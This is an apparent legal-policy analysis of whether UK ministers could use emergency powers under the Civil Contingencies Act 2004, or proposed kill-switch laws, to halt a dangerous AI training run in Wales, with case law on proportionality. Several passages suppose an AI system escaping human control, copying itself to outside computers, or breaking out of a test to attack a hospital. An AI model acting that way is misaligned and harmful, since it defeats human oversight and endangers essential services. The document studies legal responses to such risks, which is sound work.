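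There is a good textual argument against the situation reading. A danger that is about to arise will often be a threatening situation already, so the words "about to occur" would add little. In the example from Wales, they make some difference in late February, but someone could reply that the developer's plan was itself a threatening situation. Another difficulty is that slow problems such as biodiversity loss would meet the timing condition for decades, leaving only the other conditions to limit ministers' use of emergency powers.

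The *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Explanatory Notes* do not settle the matter. Their comment on section 21 only repeats the phrase. Elsewhere they give an event that "causes or may cause serious human illness" as an example of what may be an emergency. This mildly supports the situation reading, because the illness need not have begun, but the example does not mention how soon the illness would follow.

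In the Commons committee debate, Richard Allan, a Liberal Democrat, proposed adding the word "immediate" to the definition so that ministers could not use the powers against distant threats. Oliver Heald, a Conservative, supported the aim but pointed out that action may be urgent even when the damage is far off. If cattle feed carries BSE, a brain disease, people must stop using it at once, even if nobody falls ill for two years (TheyWorkForYou).

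Fiona Mactaggart, the minister, resisted the amendment, and Allan withdrew it. Her answer partly supports both readings. She said the bill already implied that the threat and its consequences must be immediate, because new powers had to be necessary and urgent. But she also gave the example of a biological agent that could cause birth defects. The damage would not appear for nine months, but the government might have to act immediately. Her two statements are consistent only if the immediacy requirement applies to the need to act.

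Overall, the situation reading is better. It follows the definition more closely and fits the minister's example, which the damage reading can fit only by stretching "about to occur" to nine months. It also makes the separate urgency requirement much more important, since little else in the triple lock would then stop ministers from acting against distant dangers.

The examples from 2004 give ministers only partial support for treating an AI training run as an emergency. With BSE and birth defects, the harmful agent already exists, people have been or soon will be exposed to it, and doctors understand how it causes harm. With the run in Wales, the run itself would have to produce the harmful thing, and experts may disagree about whether it can. A court could therefore accept the situation reading and still find no threatening situation.

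### Who must be satisfied

The monarch or senior minister who makes the regulations must be satisfied that the conditions are met. According to the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Explanatory Notes*, this decision would in practice fall mainly to the Home Secretary, though another minister might take the lead in a specialised field such as animal health. An AI emergency could presumably go to the minister responsible for technology. The Act's list of senior ministers also includes the Commissioners of the Treasury, most of whom are government whips, who organise the governing party's votes in Parliament.

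In the sections on what regulations may contain, ministers replaced the bill's word "thinks" with "is satisfied". Lord Bassam told the Lords that this was a higher test, which meant being "pretty sure" (Hansard's *HL Deb 18 November 2004 vol 666 cc1616-20* (2004)). The government saw no need to add "on reasonable grounds", because public law already requires ministers to act reasonably. "Satisfied" probably has the same meaning in section 20, which covers the conditions for making regulations.

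The minister has to be pretty sure that a situation threatens serious damage, but not that the damage will happen. If every adviser put the chance of a catastrophe at around 5%, a minister could be quite certain that the threat existed. The decision is harder if half of them put the chance at 10% and the other half think the danger is imaginary, because they then disagree about whether there is a threat at all. The minister could still side with the first group, but would need reasons for doing so. Mactaggart told the committee that one possible ground for a court challenge is that the situation did not meet the definition of an emergency (TheyWorkForYou).

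The definition may change. In a call for views on the Act from 14 July to 4 October 2026, the Cabinet Office asked about the section 1 definition, which is used for local planning, "Does the current definition reflect your understanding of an emergency?" On Part 2, it asked whether the conditions in the triple lock were still appropriate. Respondents could therefore comment on "about to occur", although the document did not raise that phrase. Its discussion of emergency powers mentions pandemics but not AI. The government promised to respond within 12 weeks of the closing date, by 27 December. Ministers can update the listed disruptions by order, but any other change to the Act's definition or conditions would need a new Act of Parliament.

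## Necessity, urgency and the other powers available in the UK

Once ministers have identified an emergency, section 21 of the Act also requires that new provision be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate an aspect or effect of the emergency, and that the need for it be urgent.

In an AI case, necessity would probably be easier to show than urgency, because no other UK law clearly lets ministers stop a dangerous training run. Urgency is harder to show because AI progress builds up over months and years, and a government with months to act can usually ask Parliament for a new law.

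### When existing law is enough

Whether a new provision is necessary depends partly on existing law. Section 21(5) of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* covers emergency regulations that would repeat an existing rule, and section 21(6) covers those that ministers could make under another Act. If the law already banned exports of a certain chip, subsection (5) would cover an emergency regulation imposing the same ban. If an Act let a minister ban those exports by order, but the minister had not yet done so, subsection (6) would apply.

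In either case, the regulation still counts as necessary if relying on the existing law, or finding out whether ministers can rely on it, would risk serious delay, or if that law "might be insufficiently effective". According to the explanatory notes to the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, this test reflects a presumption that ministers will not make emergency regulations where existing law is adequate.

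*Part 2 Emergency powers* defines a "serious delay" as one that might cause serious damage, or might seriously obstruct efforts to prevent, control or mitigate such damage. It sets no number of days, so two hours could be a serious delay during an attack on the electricity grid, while two weeks might not be if a training run has three months to go and becomes dangerous only near the end.

Under this definition, a delay can be serious even if nothing bad happens during it. Suppose a developer is about to publish a dangerous model for anyone to download. A one-day delay in stopping the release might harm nobody that day, but afterwards no authority could recall the copies.

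These tests favour ministers. It is enough that existing law "might" fall short, and the words "in particular" before the list allow other reasons why a regulation could be necessary. In 2004 the Liberal Democrat MP Alistair Carmichael proposed deleting the part that lets ministers act because they cannot quickly find out what existing law allows (TheyWorkForYou's *Conditions for making emergency regulations* (2004)). He accepted that ministers might need new powers if the existing ones were too slow. Parliament kept the part about legal uncertainty.

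That part could help ministers in an AI emergency, since nobody has established how far most existing laws apply to training a model. It would help them less if they had expected the problem for a year without asking their lawyers whether existing laws covered it.

Necessity also depends on the facts. If a developer had already agreed to stop a training run, a minister would have to explain why a legal order was still needed. Good reasons might be that the company could change its mind or that a competitor had refused to stop. Companies do sometimes pause by choice, as OpenAI did last summer, so a minister who had not asked for a pause would find it hard to show that only emergency regulations would work.

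### How the government would decide

Under *The Amber Book* (2025), the UK government's guidance on managing crises centrally, the department in charge of the emergency turns to emergency powers only after two steps. It must first conclude, after consulting its lawyers, that it cannot achieve its aim by other means or with existing powers. It then considers whether there is too little time to legislate in the normal way, or some practical obstacle to doing so.

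The department next approaches the officials who run COBR, the government's crisis committee, and obtains its own minister's agreement. A working group of departments and devolved governments settles the provisional content, COBR agrees the wording, and the government's legislative drafters review it. If the regulations apply in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, the department also consults ministers there, unless a senior minister decides there is no time. If circumstances permit, the Prime Minister takes the final decision with other senior ministers.

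This is a long list for an emergency power. Departments could shorten it by drafting regulations in advance, but the government tells local planners not to assume that emergency powers will be available.

*The Amber Book* is stricter than the Act in one respect. Section 21(5) and (6) compare emergency regulations with existing legislation, and the guidance also compares them with legislation that Parliament could still pass. Once regulations are in force, it says the government should replace them with ordinary legislation as soon as that is possible and appropriate, and then revoke them.

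A court would apply the Act, not the guidance. But the word "urgent" probably leads to much the same comparison, because a need for ministers to make law is hard to call urgent if Parliament could make the same law in time.

### Why ministers did not use Part 2 against Covid-19

Ministers used two other laws instead of Part 2 to respond to the Covid-19 pandemic, although the pandemic looked like the kind of emergency for which Parliament had passed Part 2. It threatened loss of life and the disruption of health services across the UK, and the government wanted sweeping new rules within days.

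One was the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which lets ministers make regulations to stop the spread of infection. They used it to impose England's first lockdown on 26 March 2020. In urgent cases, these regulations take effect at once and lapse after 28 days, not counting longer parliamentary breaks, unless both Houses approve them. MPs did not debate the lockdown rules until 4 May. Part 2's seven-day deadline for approval would have required a much earlier vote.

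The other was the Coronavirus Act 2020. The government introduced the bill, which was more than 300 pages long, on 19 March, and it became law on 25 March. It covered matters outside the 1984 Act, such as the emergency registration of health workers and the use of video in court hearings. It also let ministers in Scotland and Northern Ireland make public health regulations, much as ministers could already do for England. Officials could produce the bill quickly because they had drafted much of it years earlier for an influenza pandemic.

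The presumption in favour of existing law gave ministers a sound reason not to use Part 2 for the English lockdown, because the 1984 Act was available. When the businessman Simon Dolan challenged the lockdown rules, the Court of Appeal held that the 1984 Act authorised them.

Jacob Rees-Mogg, then Leader of the House of Commons, gave MPs a broader reason on 19 March. He said that, on the legal advice available, the government had known about the problem too early for it to qualify as an emergency under the Civil Contingencies Act, so the proper course was to bring a bill to Parliament.

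The Conservative MP David Davis disagreed, arguing that ministers could have used the 2004 Act, which would have given Parliament much tighter control. The Coronavirus Act was to last two years rather than 30 days, with a Commons vote every six months on whether to keep its temporary powers. The Commons' Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee later suggested that Part 2 of the 2004 Act could have served as a stopgap while MPs examined the Coronavirus Bill properly.

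The critics have the stronger argument about the Act's wording. Neither section 19 nor section 21 requires an emergency to be unexpected. Under section 21, the need for new provision must be urgent now, even if ministers could have dealt with it earlier. A flood that follows years of neglected repairs is still an emergency, and a rule that took away ministers' powers because they had been slow to act would harm the people affected by the flood.

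Rees-Mogg's argument is stronger if it is about how much time remained. Parliament passed a very long bill in six days, so ministers did not need to act without Parliament. This is a reason to think the urgency condition was not met for most of the bill's measures, but it does not show that there was no emergency.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 2 report covers political decision-making during the pandemic. According to the Cabinet Office's summary, the Inquiry recommended a review of Part 2, including whether it could provide an interim framework early in a serious emergency until Parliament passes more specific legislation with appropriate safeguards. The Inquiry also wanted the government to consider what safeguards should apply if ministers used Part 2 in a pandemic.

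The Part 2 powers remain unused. In the same document, from July 2026, the government explained that it usually prefers laws written for one sector, such as energy or water, because Parliament has already examined whether the powers in them are proportionate, and the people who have to use or obey those powers know about them in advance. Both are good reasons, but they apply only where such a law exists. In March 2020 ministers had a public health law and the draft of another. For AI they have no comparable law and, as far as is publicly known, no government bill ready to introduce.

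### Urgency when a danger builds up slowly

A pandemic can double in size within a few days, so the harm from waiting soon becomes obvious. AI abilities grow more slowly. At METR's estimated doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that the best models can complete grows by about 5% in a week and 21% in 30 days. If the best model could complete 27-hour tasks today, its successor could complete tasks of about 28 hours after a week and 33 hours after a month.

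| Time to act | Growth at a 3.6-month doubling time | Comparable legal timescale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 5% | Passing the Coronavirus Act, or Parliament's deadline for approving emergency regulations |
| 30 days | 21% | The longest life of one set of emergency regulations |
| 1 year | About tenfold | Less time than Parliament has so far spent on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill |

A minister who relied only on this trend would struggle to explain why Parliament could not have another week. The same would be true every week for a year, by the end of which abilities would have grown tenfold. Ministers would also struggle to identify a month in which the danger became greater, because a monthly rise of 21% is well within the uncertainty of a single time-horizon estimate.

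However, the percentages measure the length of tasks, and danger need not grow at the same rate. A slight improvement that lets an AI system copy itself to outside computers, for example, may raise its risk of escaping from low to high. If such a threshold exists, one ordinary week of progress could increase the danger far more than the weeks before it, and nobody might know in advance which week that will be.

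Ministers would therefore do better to base their case for urgency on a particular event than on a trend. The developer in Wales, for example, plans to start a three-month training run on 1 March. If government scientists discover the danger on 26 February, even a very fast bill might come too late, but if they discover it in early December, Parliament has nearly three months to legislate and the case for emergency regulations is weak.

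Suppose instead that ministers learn of the danger in December, do nothing, and invoke Part 2 at the end of February. They would be too late to call it an emergency on Rees-Mogg's reasoning, but they could still succeed on the Act's wording, because the need would be urgent by then, whoever was to blame. In practice their delay would still count against them, since a court might ask why they had thought the danger could wait, and MPs could ask the same before voting on the regulations.

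The start of the run may not be the right deadline either. A developer can stop training halfway through, so the government may have until the system becomes hard to control to act. Experts who agree that the run is dangerous may disagree about whether that would happen in the second week or the tenth. This affects urgency, because Parliament has little time if the second week is a serious possibility but plenty if every credible estimate is close to the end of the run.

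The Act's definition of serious delay gives ministers some help here, because it counts a lost chance of prevention as a harm of waiting. The urgency condition in section 21(4) does not use the phrase, but ministers could argue by analogy that a need is urgent when waiting for Parliament would seriously obstruct prevention, even if the damage itself is a year away. This fits the example of BSE in cattle feed from the 2004 debates.

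Part 2 would work best for AI as a bridge until Parliament can legislate, which is how the Inquiry described its use in other emergencies. Ministers could halt a run for up to 30 days and introduce a bill at the same time. They would need to show only that action in the first few weeks could not wait for the bill. A second or third set of regulations would be much harder to justify, because Parliament would by then have had time to legislate, and a government that had not introduced a bill would have to explain why.

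### Existing powers that might reach an AI developer

Several UK laws allow a public authority to stop a company from doing something. Parliament passed them for other purposes, and each has a gap when applied to training a dangerous model.

| Law | What it allows | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| National Security and Investment Act 2021 | Ministers can block, or set conditions on, deals that give someone control of a company or an asset such as technology | A company that trains its own model need not have acquired anything |
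| Export controls | Ministers can stop controlled goods or technology from leaving the UK | They do not stop work that stays in the UK |
| UK data protection law | The regulator can ban a use of personal data | The danger may have nothing to do with personal data |
| Online Safety Act 2023 | Ofcom, the communications regulator, can act against online services over illegal or harmful content | It does not regulate training, or a model that only the developer's staff use |
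| Energy Act 1976 | Ministers can restrict the use of electricity in an energy emergency | The emergency must affect fuel or electricity supplies |
| Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 | An inspector can prohibit an activity that involves a risk of serious personal injury | The route from a training run to an injury is long and disputed |
| Investigatory Powers Act 2016 | Ministers can order a telecommunications operator to take steps for national security | Many AI developers and data centres may not be telecommunications operators |

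In 2023 Italy's data protection authority used the EU's version of data protection law to make OpenAI suspend ChatGPT in Italy for about a month. The authority was concerned about users' data and children's access, and OpenAI restored the service after making changes. A regulator could not use the same power against a well-run training project merely because the resulting model might be uncontrollable.

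The health and safety power comes close to what ministers would want. An inspector can issue a prohibition notice if an activity involves, or will involve, a risk of serious personal injury, and the notice can take effect immediately. The Act protects members of the public as well as employees, and does not require a national emergency.

But Parliament designed the power for dangers that an inspector can see and understand, such as unguarded machines and unsafe scaffolding. An inspector who prohibited a training run would have to defend an opinion about a system that did not yet exist. The company could appeal to an employment tribunal, which would be an unusual forum for a dispute about recursive self-improvement.

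The Investigatory Powers Act has a more direct link to emergency law. A notice under the Act can require a telecommunications operator to take steps to deal with an emergency, as defined in Part 1 of the Civil Contingencies Act. A judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must approve the notice. The definition of a telecommunications operator is broad and may include some cloud companies. But a minister who used such a notice to stop an AI company's research would be stretching a power that Parliament granted mainly to support the intelligence services.

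These gaps make it easier to show that emergency regulations are necessary. In a pandemic, ministers have to explain why public health law is not enough, whereas in an AI emergency they could give a credible reason why each law in the table "might be insufficiently effective". The exception would be a case that fits one of the laws well, such as the sale of a dangerous model to a foreign buyer, where ministers would be expected to use their powers over acquisitions or exports.

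### Proposals for a power to shut AI down

Several groups want Parliament to fill these gaps before an emergency happens. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, made proposals in September 2025, and ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on developing superintelligence, has drafted a bill. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly everything. In Parliament, debate has centred on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would update the UK's rules on computer network security and extend them to data centres.

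The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) with support from Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs. Under the amendment, regulations could give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre or of AI systems that it runs. The powers would depend on an "AI security or operational emergency", which the amendment defines in three parts.

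The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that a relevant network and information system had suffered a security or operational compromise. An AI system "used or deployed" by a data centre must have caused or contributed to the compromise. The compromise must also pose a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life.

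Only the last part covers future events. The catastrophe need not have happened, but the compromise must already exist, because the text requires that there "is" one. NC12 would therefore not apply to the training run in Wales if no network had been compromised, however strong the evidence of danger. By contrast, Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act covers an emergency that is "about to occur".

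The words "used or deployed" are a second reason that most training runs are excluded. NC12 defines them as made available to a substantial number of individuals in the UK, or to providers and operators of essential services. A model still in training normally meets neither description. If an unreleased model broke out of a test and attacked a hospital, there would be a compromise, but the model that caused it would probably not count as used or deployed. A model made available to a developer's own staff might count if the developer has a large British workforce, since those staff could arguably be a substantial number of individuals.

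On 2 June 2026, Sobel described to MPs a much broader power, which the government could use when things went wrong "or where there is sufficient evidence that things will go wrong". Sobel said it would cover both AI-driven cyberattacks and the development of superintelligent AI in UK data centres (Sobel, 2026, *Preparedness for National Emergencies*).

The amendment mentions superintelligent AI only in a list of subjects for a report that the Secretary of State would have to give Parliament every six months, which does not support that description. Evidence that things will go wrong would be enough only if something had already gone wrong. A court would probably look first at the definition, and a developer challenging a shutdown order would certainly quote it.

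NC12 does contain one preventive power, attached to its rules for data centres. Data centres used for training or running AI would have to install equipment to carry out a shutdown order, keep secure communication channels to receive one and hold regular exercises. Failure to comply would be an offence. Regulations could let the Secretary of State close premises or turn off systems on a reasonable belief that such an offence "may be about to be committed". The power could be used during a training run to close a data centre that lacked the equipment, but not one that had followed the rules, even if its model was more dangerous.

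Those practical requirements may be the most useful part of the proposal. Sobel told MPs that no "big red button" exists to shut down a dangerous data centre. There is no such equipment and no power written for the purpose, though ministers might be able to order a shutdown under Part 2. The operator receiving that order might never have practised a shutdown and might have no quick way to confirm that the order was genuine.

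NC12 would also protect affected companies more than Part 2 does in some respects. The Secretary of State would have to report to Parliament within seven days of giving a direction and try to arrange a debate in each House. If ministers closed premises over a suspected offence, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the requirements or award compensation.

A narrow power like this could affect how ministers use the broad one. If NC12 became law and worked well against an attack by a deployed AI system, the presumption in favour of existing law would point ministers towards it rather than Part 2. Part 2 would remain available for a model still in training, but a developer might argue that Parliament had considered AI emergencies and deliberately left training alone. That argument should not defeat the clear words of Part 2, but ministers would find it awkward to answer.

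### The government's response and the Bill's progress

The Commons completed the Bill's report stage on 16 June. According to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), MPs voted on three amendments that day and rejected, by 255 votes to 77, one that would have required a national strategy on digital sovereignty. The Bill then went to the House of Lords, where the idea of a shutdown power soon came up again.

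In September, peers called for a "kill switch" for powerful AI systems used in the UK, calling it a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported the argument that Britain also needed to rely less on foreign technology. A power to shut down "dangerous" systems would raise the same drafting questions as NC12. Parliament would have to decide whether a system that nobody has used yet can count as dangerous, and what evidence of danger a minister needs.

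The government rejected the idea, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the same system remained available or was developed elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026, reposting a BBC report).

This is a strong objection to relying on a British kill switch against a model that runs in American data centres. It also applies to a British ban on training if a foreign company is only weeks behind. It is much weaker when the dangerous system is running in a British data centre and attacking British hospitals, since shutting down the computers could stop or at least slow the attack. The same objection applies to emergency regulations under Part 2, which the government has not suggested abolishing.

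In October, the Minister for Artificial Intelligence told MPs in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), that the UK must prepare for serious incidents in which AI agents act beyond their instructions. The government proposed to set up a specialist team to respond to major incidents of this kind and to consider changing the Bill to protect essential services.

A government amendment followed on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it would help the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. The amendment starts from incidents that have already occurred, so although it could give the government better evidence about the next danger, it is not a power to halt a training run on the basis of forecasts.

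Smith (2026), a critic of the amendment, wrote in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and make them test their own models, with sanctions for those that refused. A foreign developer could come within the Bill as a critical supplier if, for example, a British energy company used its model. Smith objected that Parliament had little time to examine the clause and that Britain depends on quick access to foreign models.

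Even on Smith's account, the clause reaches developers through the essential services that depend on them. An unreleased model with no outside customers might again fall outside it, although inspections of the developer could still reveal something about the model. The clause would mainly help ministers obtain evidence, and they would need another power to act on that evidence.

The Bill would also let ministers give directions on national security grounds, which might apply to a data centre. MPs have worried about how Parliament would oversee secret directions. In committee, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether some part of Parliament could examine them, even in redacted form, and the minister said yes. Spencer later complained that a follow-up letter said something slightly different (Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh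 sitting) Debate* (2026)). A direction against an AI company would raise the same question, because much of the evidence would be secret too.

Other parts of the Bill would improve information flow in an emergency. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) describes a duty on regulated organisations to report significant incidents within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72. The duty would cover some incidents that had compromised a system's security but not yet disrupted a service, so ministers might hear about an AI intrusion before it did much damage.

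The Bill is not yet law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to consider the Bill again on 7 December. Both Houses must agree on the same text before it can receive Royal Assent. The government's AI clause will then need secondary legislation and a consultation with industry before it has much practical effect. If an AI emergency arose this winter, ministers would therefore have to choose from Part 2, a new emergency bill and the imperfect laws they already have.

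## Proportionality in UK law and an order to halt AI training

If ministers used Part 2 of the Act against a training run, section 22 would let them include in the regulations any provision that they were satisfied was appropriate for preventing, controlling or mitigating an aspect or effect of the emergency. Section 23 also requires the effect of the provision to be "in due proportion" to that aspect or effect.

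A provision is appropriate if it suits its purpose, and in due proportion if its effect is no greater than the danger warrants. Switching off every data centre in Wales might be appropriate for stopping one dangerous system, but it would be out of proportion if closing a single building would be enough. Under section 20(5), the declaration at the start of the regulations must cover both tests and compatibility with Convention rights.

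### What an order could contain

Section 22 lists the purposes that regulations may serve, which include protecting energy supplies, communications and banks. An order to halt training would probably rely on a different listed purpose, protecting human life, health or safety. Ministers could ban training runs or seize equipment, and they could also allow runs under licence, require developers to supply information and set up a tribunal to hear complaints.

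Criminal penalties would be a weak means of enforcement. Only a magistrates' court or, in Scotland, a sheriff sitting without a jury can try an offence under the regulations. The maximum penalty is three months in prison and a level 5 fine. Level 5 fines have had no upper limit in England and Wales since 2015, but in Scotland the limit is £5,000, a negligible amount for a large AI developer. Ministers might prefer to take control of the equipment.

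If ministers make the regulations while Parliament is on a longer break, Parliament has to return within five days, and the seven-day deadline for approval still applies. The regulations lapse after 30 days at most, but anything already done under them stands. A developer can save a half-trained model and continue later, so a pause would end when the regulations lapse. Deleting the model would be permanent, so ministers would need much stronger reasons to order it.

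### Why courts can quash emergency regulations

The Human Rights Act treats an order as primary legislation to the extent that it amends an Act of Parliament, and courts cannot quash primary legislation. Ministers could therefore have stopped courts from quashing parts of emergency regulations by using those parts to amend an Act. Section 30(2) of the Civil Contingencies Act prevents this by making all emergency regulations subordinate legislation for human rights purposes. Nothing in Part 2 of that Act obliges ministers to breach Convention rights, so a court can quash regulations that breach them.

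Courts can still review the regulations after Parliament approves them. In the UK Supreme Court's 2013 judgment on Bank Mellat, an Iranian commercial bank, Lord Sumption explained that an order remains the minister's own even after both Houses approve it, so the court reviews the minister's decision to make the order, not Parliament's decision to approve it. He thought judges should be cautious about overturning general policy that Parliament had considered, but Parliament knows much less about the facts when an order targets one company.

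### The four questions and the order against Bank Mellat

Lord Sumption also set out the four questions that a British court asks about a restriction on a Convention right:

1. Importance of the aim: is it important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
2. Rational connection: is the measure rationally connected to the aim?
3. Less intrusive means: could the authority have used a milder measure without unacceptably compromising the aim?
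4. Fair balance: considering all this and the severity of the consequences, does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests?

Lord Reed, who agreed on the test but not the result, explained that a court assesses fair balance by weighing the damage to people's rights against the importance of the aim, counting that importance only to the extent that the measure will help to achieve it. Preventing a catastrophe is a very important aim, but it can justify only limited damage to rights if the order would barely reduce the risk.

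The case began on Friday 9 October 2009, when the Treasury ordered every financial firm in the UK to stop dealing with Bank Mellat and an Iranian shipping line. The order took effect on Monday morning under the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008, which allows such orders against the risk from a foreign nuclear weapons programme if they are proportionate to that risk. Committees of both Houses approved it within four weeks. The bank estimated that it lost about $25 million a year in revenue, and it could not draw on €183 million deposited with its London subsidiary.

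Ministers had told Parliament that Bank Mellat had served an organisation on a UN sanctions list and had been involved in financing Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. The High Court judge accepted only part of this, finding that the bank had served two companies involved in the programmes but had not known about their role, and that it ran a conscientious system for avoiding customers on the UN list. The judge upheld the order anyway, because weapons buyers could misuse even a careful bank.

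The Supreme Court quashed the order on two grounds. One, decided by five votes to four, was that singling out Bank Mellat was irrational and disproportionate, according to the court's official summary of *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013). Lord Sumption accepted that nuclear proliferation was serious enough to justify a precautionary approach, and that shutting out any Iranian bank might cause Iran some difficulty. But if the problem was a general risk of banking, it applied equally to comparable Iranian banks that British firms could still use. The Treasury thought ordinary sanctions and risk warnings were enough for those banks, and could not explain why they were not enough for Bank Mellat. The order was also much less effective because business could move to the other banks.

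Lord Reed thought the choice of bank made sense. The UN and the EU had also targeted individual banks where they had evidence against them, and most of the other Iranian banks with British subsidiaries already faced some restrictions. He considered the bank's losses modest for an institution with 33 million accounts and noted that the order was temporary.

The second ground was procedural. The court held, by six votes to three, that the Treasury should have let the bank respond before making the order, because the order named its targets, took effect almost at once and rested on facts that the bank knew best. For example, the Treasury had wrongly believed that the Iranian state controlled the bank. Ministers need not give notice where it would reveal secret intelligence or help the target evade the order, but the bank could rearrange its business just as easily after the order was made.

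Lord Reed read the 2008 Act's requirement of proportionality to the risk as importing the same test, except for the importance of the aim, which Parliament had already settled. A court could well read "due proportion" in the Civil Contingencies Act the same way. However, that Act requires the minister to be satisfied of due proportion, so judges would mainly check whether the minister could reasonably be satisfied, whereas on Convention rights they reach their own conclusion.

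### How much weight ministers' predictions carry

The Supreme Court was more favourable to ministers in 2025, in a case about sanctions over Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Eugene Shvidler, a British citizen, challenged an order that froze his assets worldwide. In a linked appeal, the company Dalston Projects challenged the detention of its yacht in London. Neither could easily dispute the importance of the sanctions' aim, so much of the argument was about whether the measures would help achieve it.

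In *Shvidler (Appellant) v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), the majority of the UK Supreme Court held that ministers needed to show only "some plausible contribution" to the sanctions' aim. Nobody could show that freezing one man's money would change President Putin's conduct, but the contribution could come from the combined effect of all the measures taken by the UK and its partners. The judges also accepted a less direct connection between measure and aim because the aim was so important. All five judges dismissed the yacht appeal, and four of the five dismissed Shvidler's.

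Zybutz (2025) explained in *Supreme Court upholds sanctions on Eugene Shvidler and Dalston Projects in test* that the court has to assess proportionality for itself but gives the executive wide latitude in judging how to respond to Russia. The majority reasoned that ministers have special responsibility for national security and foreign policy, and are more competent than judges to predict what will work.

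The full judgment, published by the National Archives, also lets ministers rely on evidence gathered after they imposed a measure, provided they have kept it under review. A court considers all the evidence available at the hearing. If ministers ordered a halt to training, a month of further tests might therefore strengthen the case for the order or remove it. According to the judgment, the Treasury lost the Bank Mellat case because neither its old reasons nor its new ones justified the order, not merely because it had changed them.

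Lord Leggatt dissented on Shvidler's appeal, finding no rational connection between freezing Shvidler's assets and the aim of the sanctions. He also rejected the idea that ministers are better than judges at deciding whether their own order strikes a fair balance, and said that judges who defer on this point abdicate their responsibility. He considered it oppressive that Shvidler could not even buy food without the government's permission. The title of Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court’s judgment in Shvidler* (2025) compares the dissent to *Liversidge v Anderson*, a wartime case about detention without trial in which Lord Atkin dissented alone and later judges came to agree with him.

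The majority's approach would help ministers who had to act on a disputed forecast about AI, but perhaps less than it helped them with Russia, because the main dispute would be scientific and the developer's engineers might know more about the system than anyone in government. Judges would have good reason to defer to a minister who relied on a careful assessment by government scientists, particularly if it drew on secret evidence, but not to one who had only read the public trend data.

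### Three possible orders

Suppose the developer in Wales is about to start its three-month training run. Government scientists have tested its current model and believe the next one could escape human control. Other experts think the tests don't show this. Ministers have established that there is an emergency and an urgent need for new law, and are considering three orders.

| Order | What it requires | Who bears the cost |
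|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Anyone planning a run above a set size must tell the government when and where it will take place and give it the results of safety tests | All large developers, to a small extent |
| Ban | Nobody in the UK may start or continue a run above that size for 30 days | All developers with large runs |
| Shutdown | The operator of the Welsh data centre must turn it off for 30 days | The operator, the developer and the data centre's other customers |

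The main right at stake is the peaceful enjoyment of possessions, under Article 1 of Protocol 1 to the Convention. Possessions include buildings, computers and the goodwill of an established business, but probably not the profits a company hopes to make from a model that does not yet exist. The ban and the shutdown would restrict the use of property without taking it away. The European Court of Human Rights normally expects a state to compensate owners when it takes their property, but not always when it restricts how they use it. The reporting order might also affect the privacy of business correspondence, which Article 8 protects.

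The aim of all three orders is important enough if ministers describe it as preventing a system from escaping and causing serious harm. "Slowing down AI" would be a weaker description, because faster progress is not in itself a harm.

Weak evidence has little effect on the reporting order's rational connection to its aim, which is to find out more. The ban depends on the assumption that larger runs are more dangerous. If the scientists' main worry is a new training method, a developer could use it in a smaller run, and the ban would stop harmless projects without preventing the danger. The shutdown needs evidence about the specific developer. If ministers have only general evidence that AI progress is accelerating, they will have to explain why they chose this data centre and not the others. The Treasury lost because it could not justify a similar choice.

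Disagreement among experts matters more when a court considers less intrusive means. If the system could become dangerous only in the tenth week, ministers could let training begin and test the model as it develops, but testing might come too late if the second week is a serious possibility. The shutdown is also harder to justify because ministers could instead order the developer to stop this run, without affecting the data centre's other customers. They would have to explain why such an order would not work, for example because they could not check that the run had stopped. Lord Reed warned that a judge can nearly always imagine something slightly less drastic, so an alternative has to be realistic.

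A hypothetical calculation shows how probability affects the fair balance. Suppose an escape would do £100 billion of damage. The ban or the shutdown would reduce its probability by only a tenth, because each only delays the run, and reporting would reduce it by a hundredth. Reporting would cost £100,000 in total, the ban £60 million and the shutdown £200 million.

| Chance of an escape | Expected damage avoided by reporting | Expected damage avoided by the ban or the shutdown | Orders that avoid more damage than they cost |
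|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £100 million | £1 billion | All three |
| 1% | £10 million | £100 million | Reporting and the ban |
| 0.1% | £1 million | £10 million | Reporting |

No judge would decide a case by a calculation like this, and real estimates would be far less exact. But if credible experts put the chance anywhere between 0.1% and 10%, ministers can defend the reporting order at any estimate in that range, but the shutdown only at the highest ones. After Shvidler, a court would probably let ministers rely on a high estimate if they gave good reasons for preferring it. Lord Leggatt would presumably still want judges to strike the balance themselves.

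### How the details could save or sink an order

Ministers could improve the ban by matching its scope to the evidence. If the danger comes from a particular training method, the regulations should cover every developer that uses it, whatever the size of the training run. This would be much easier to defend than naming a single company, even if only one company was using the method.

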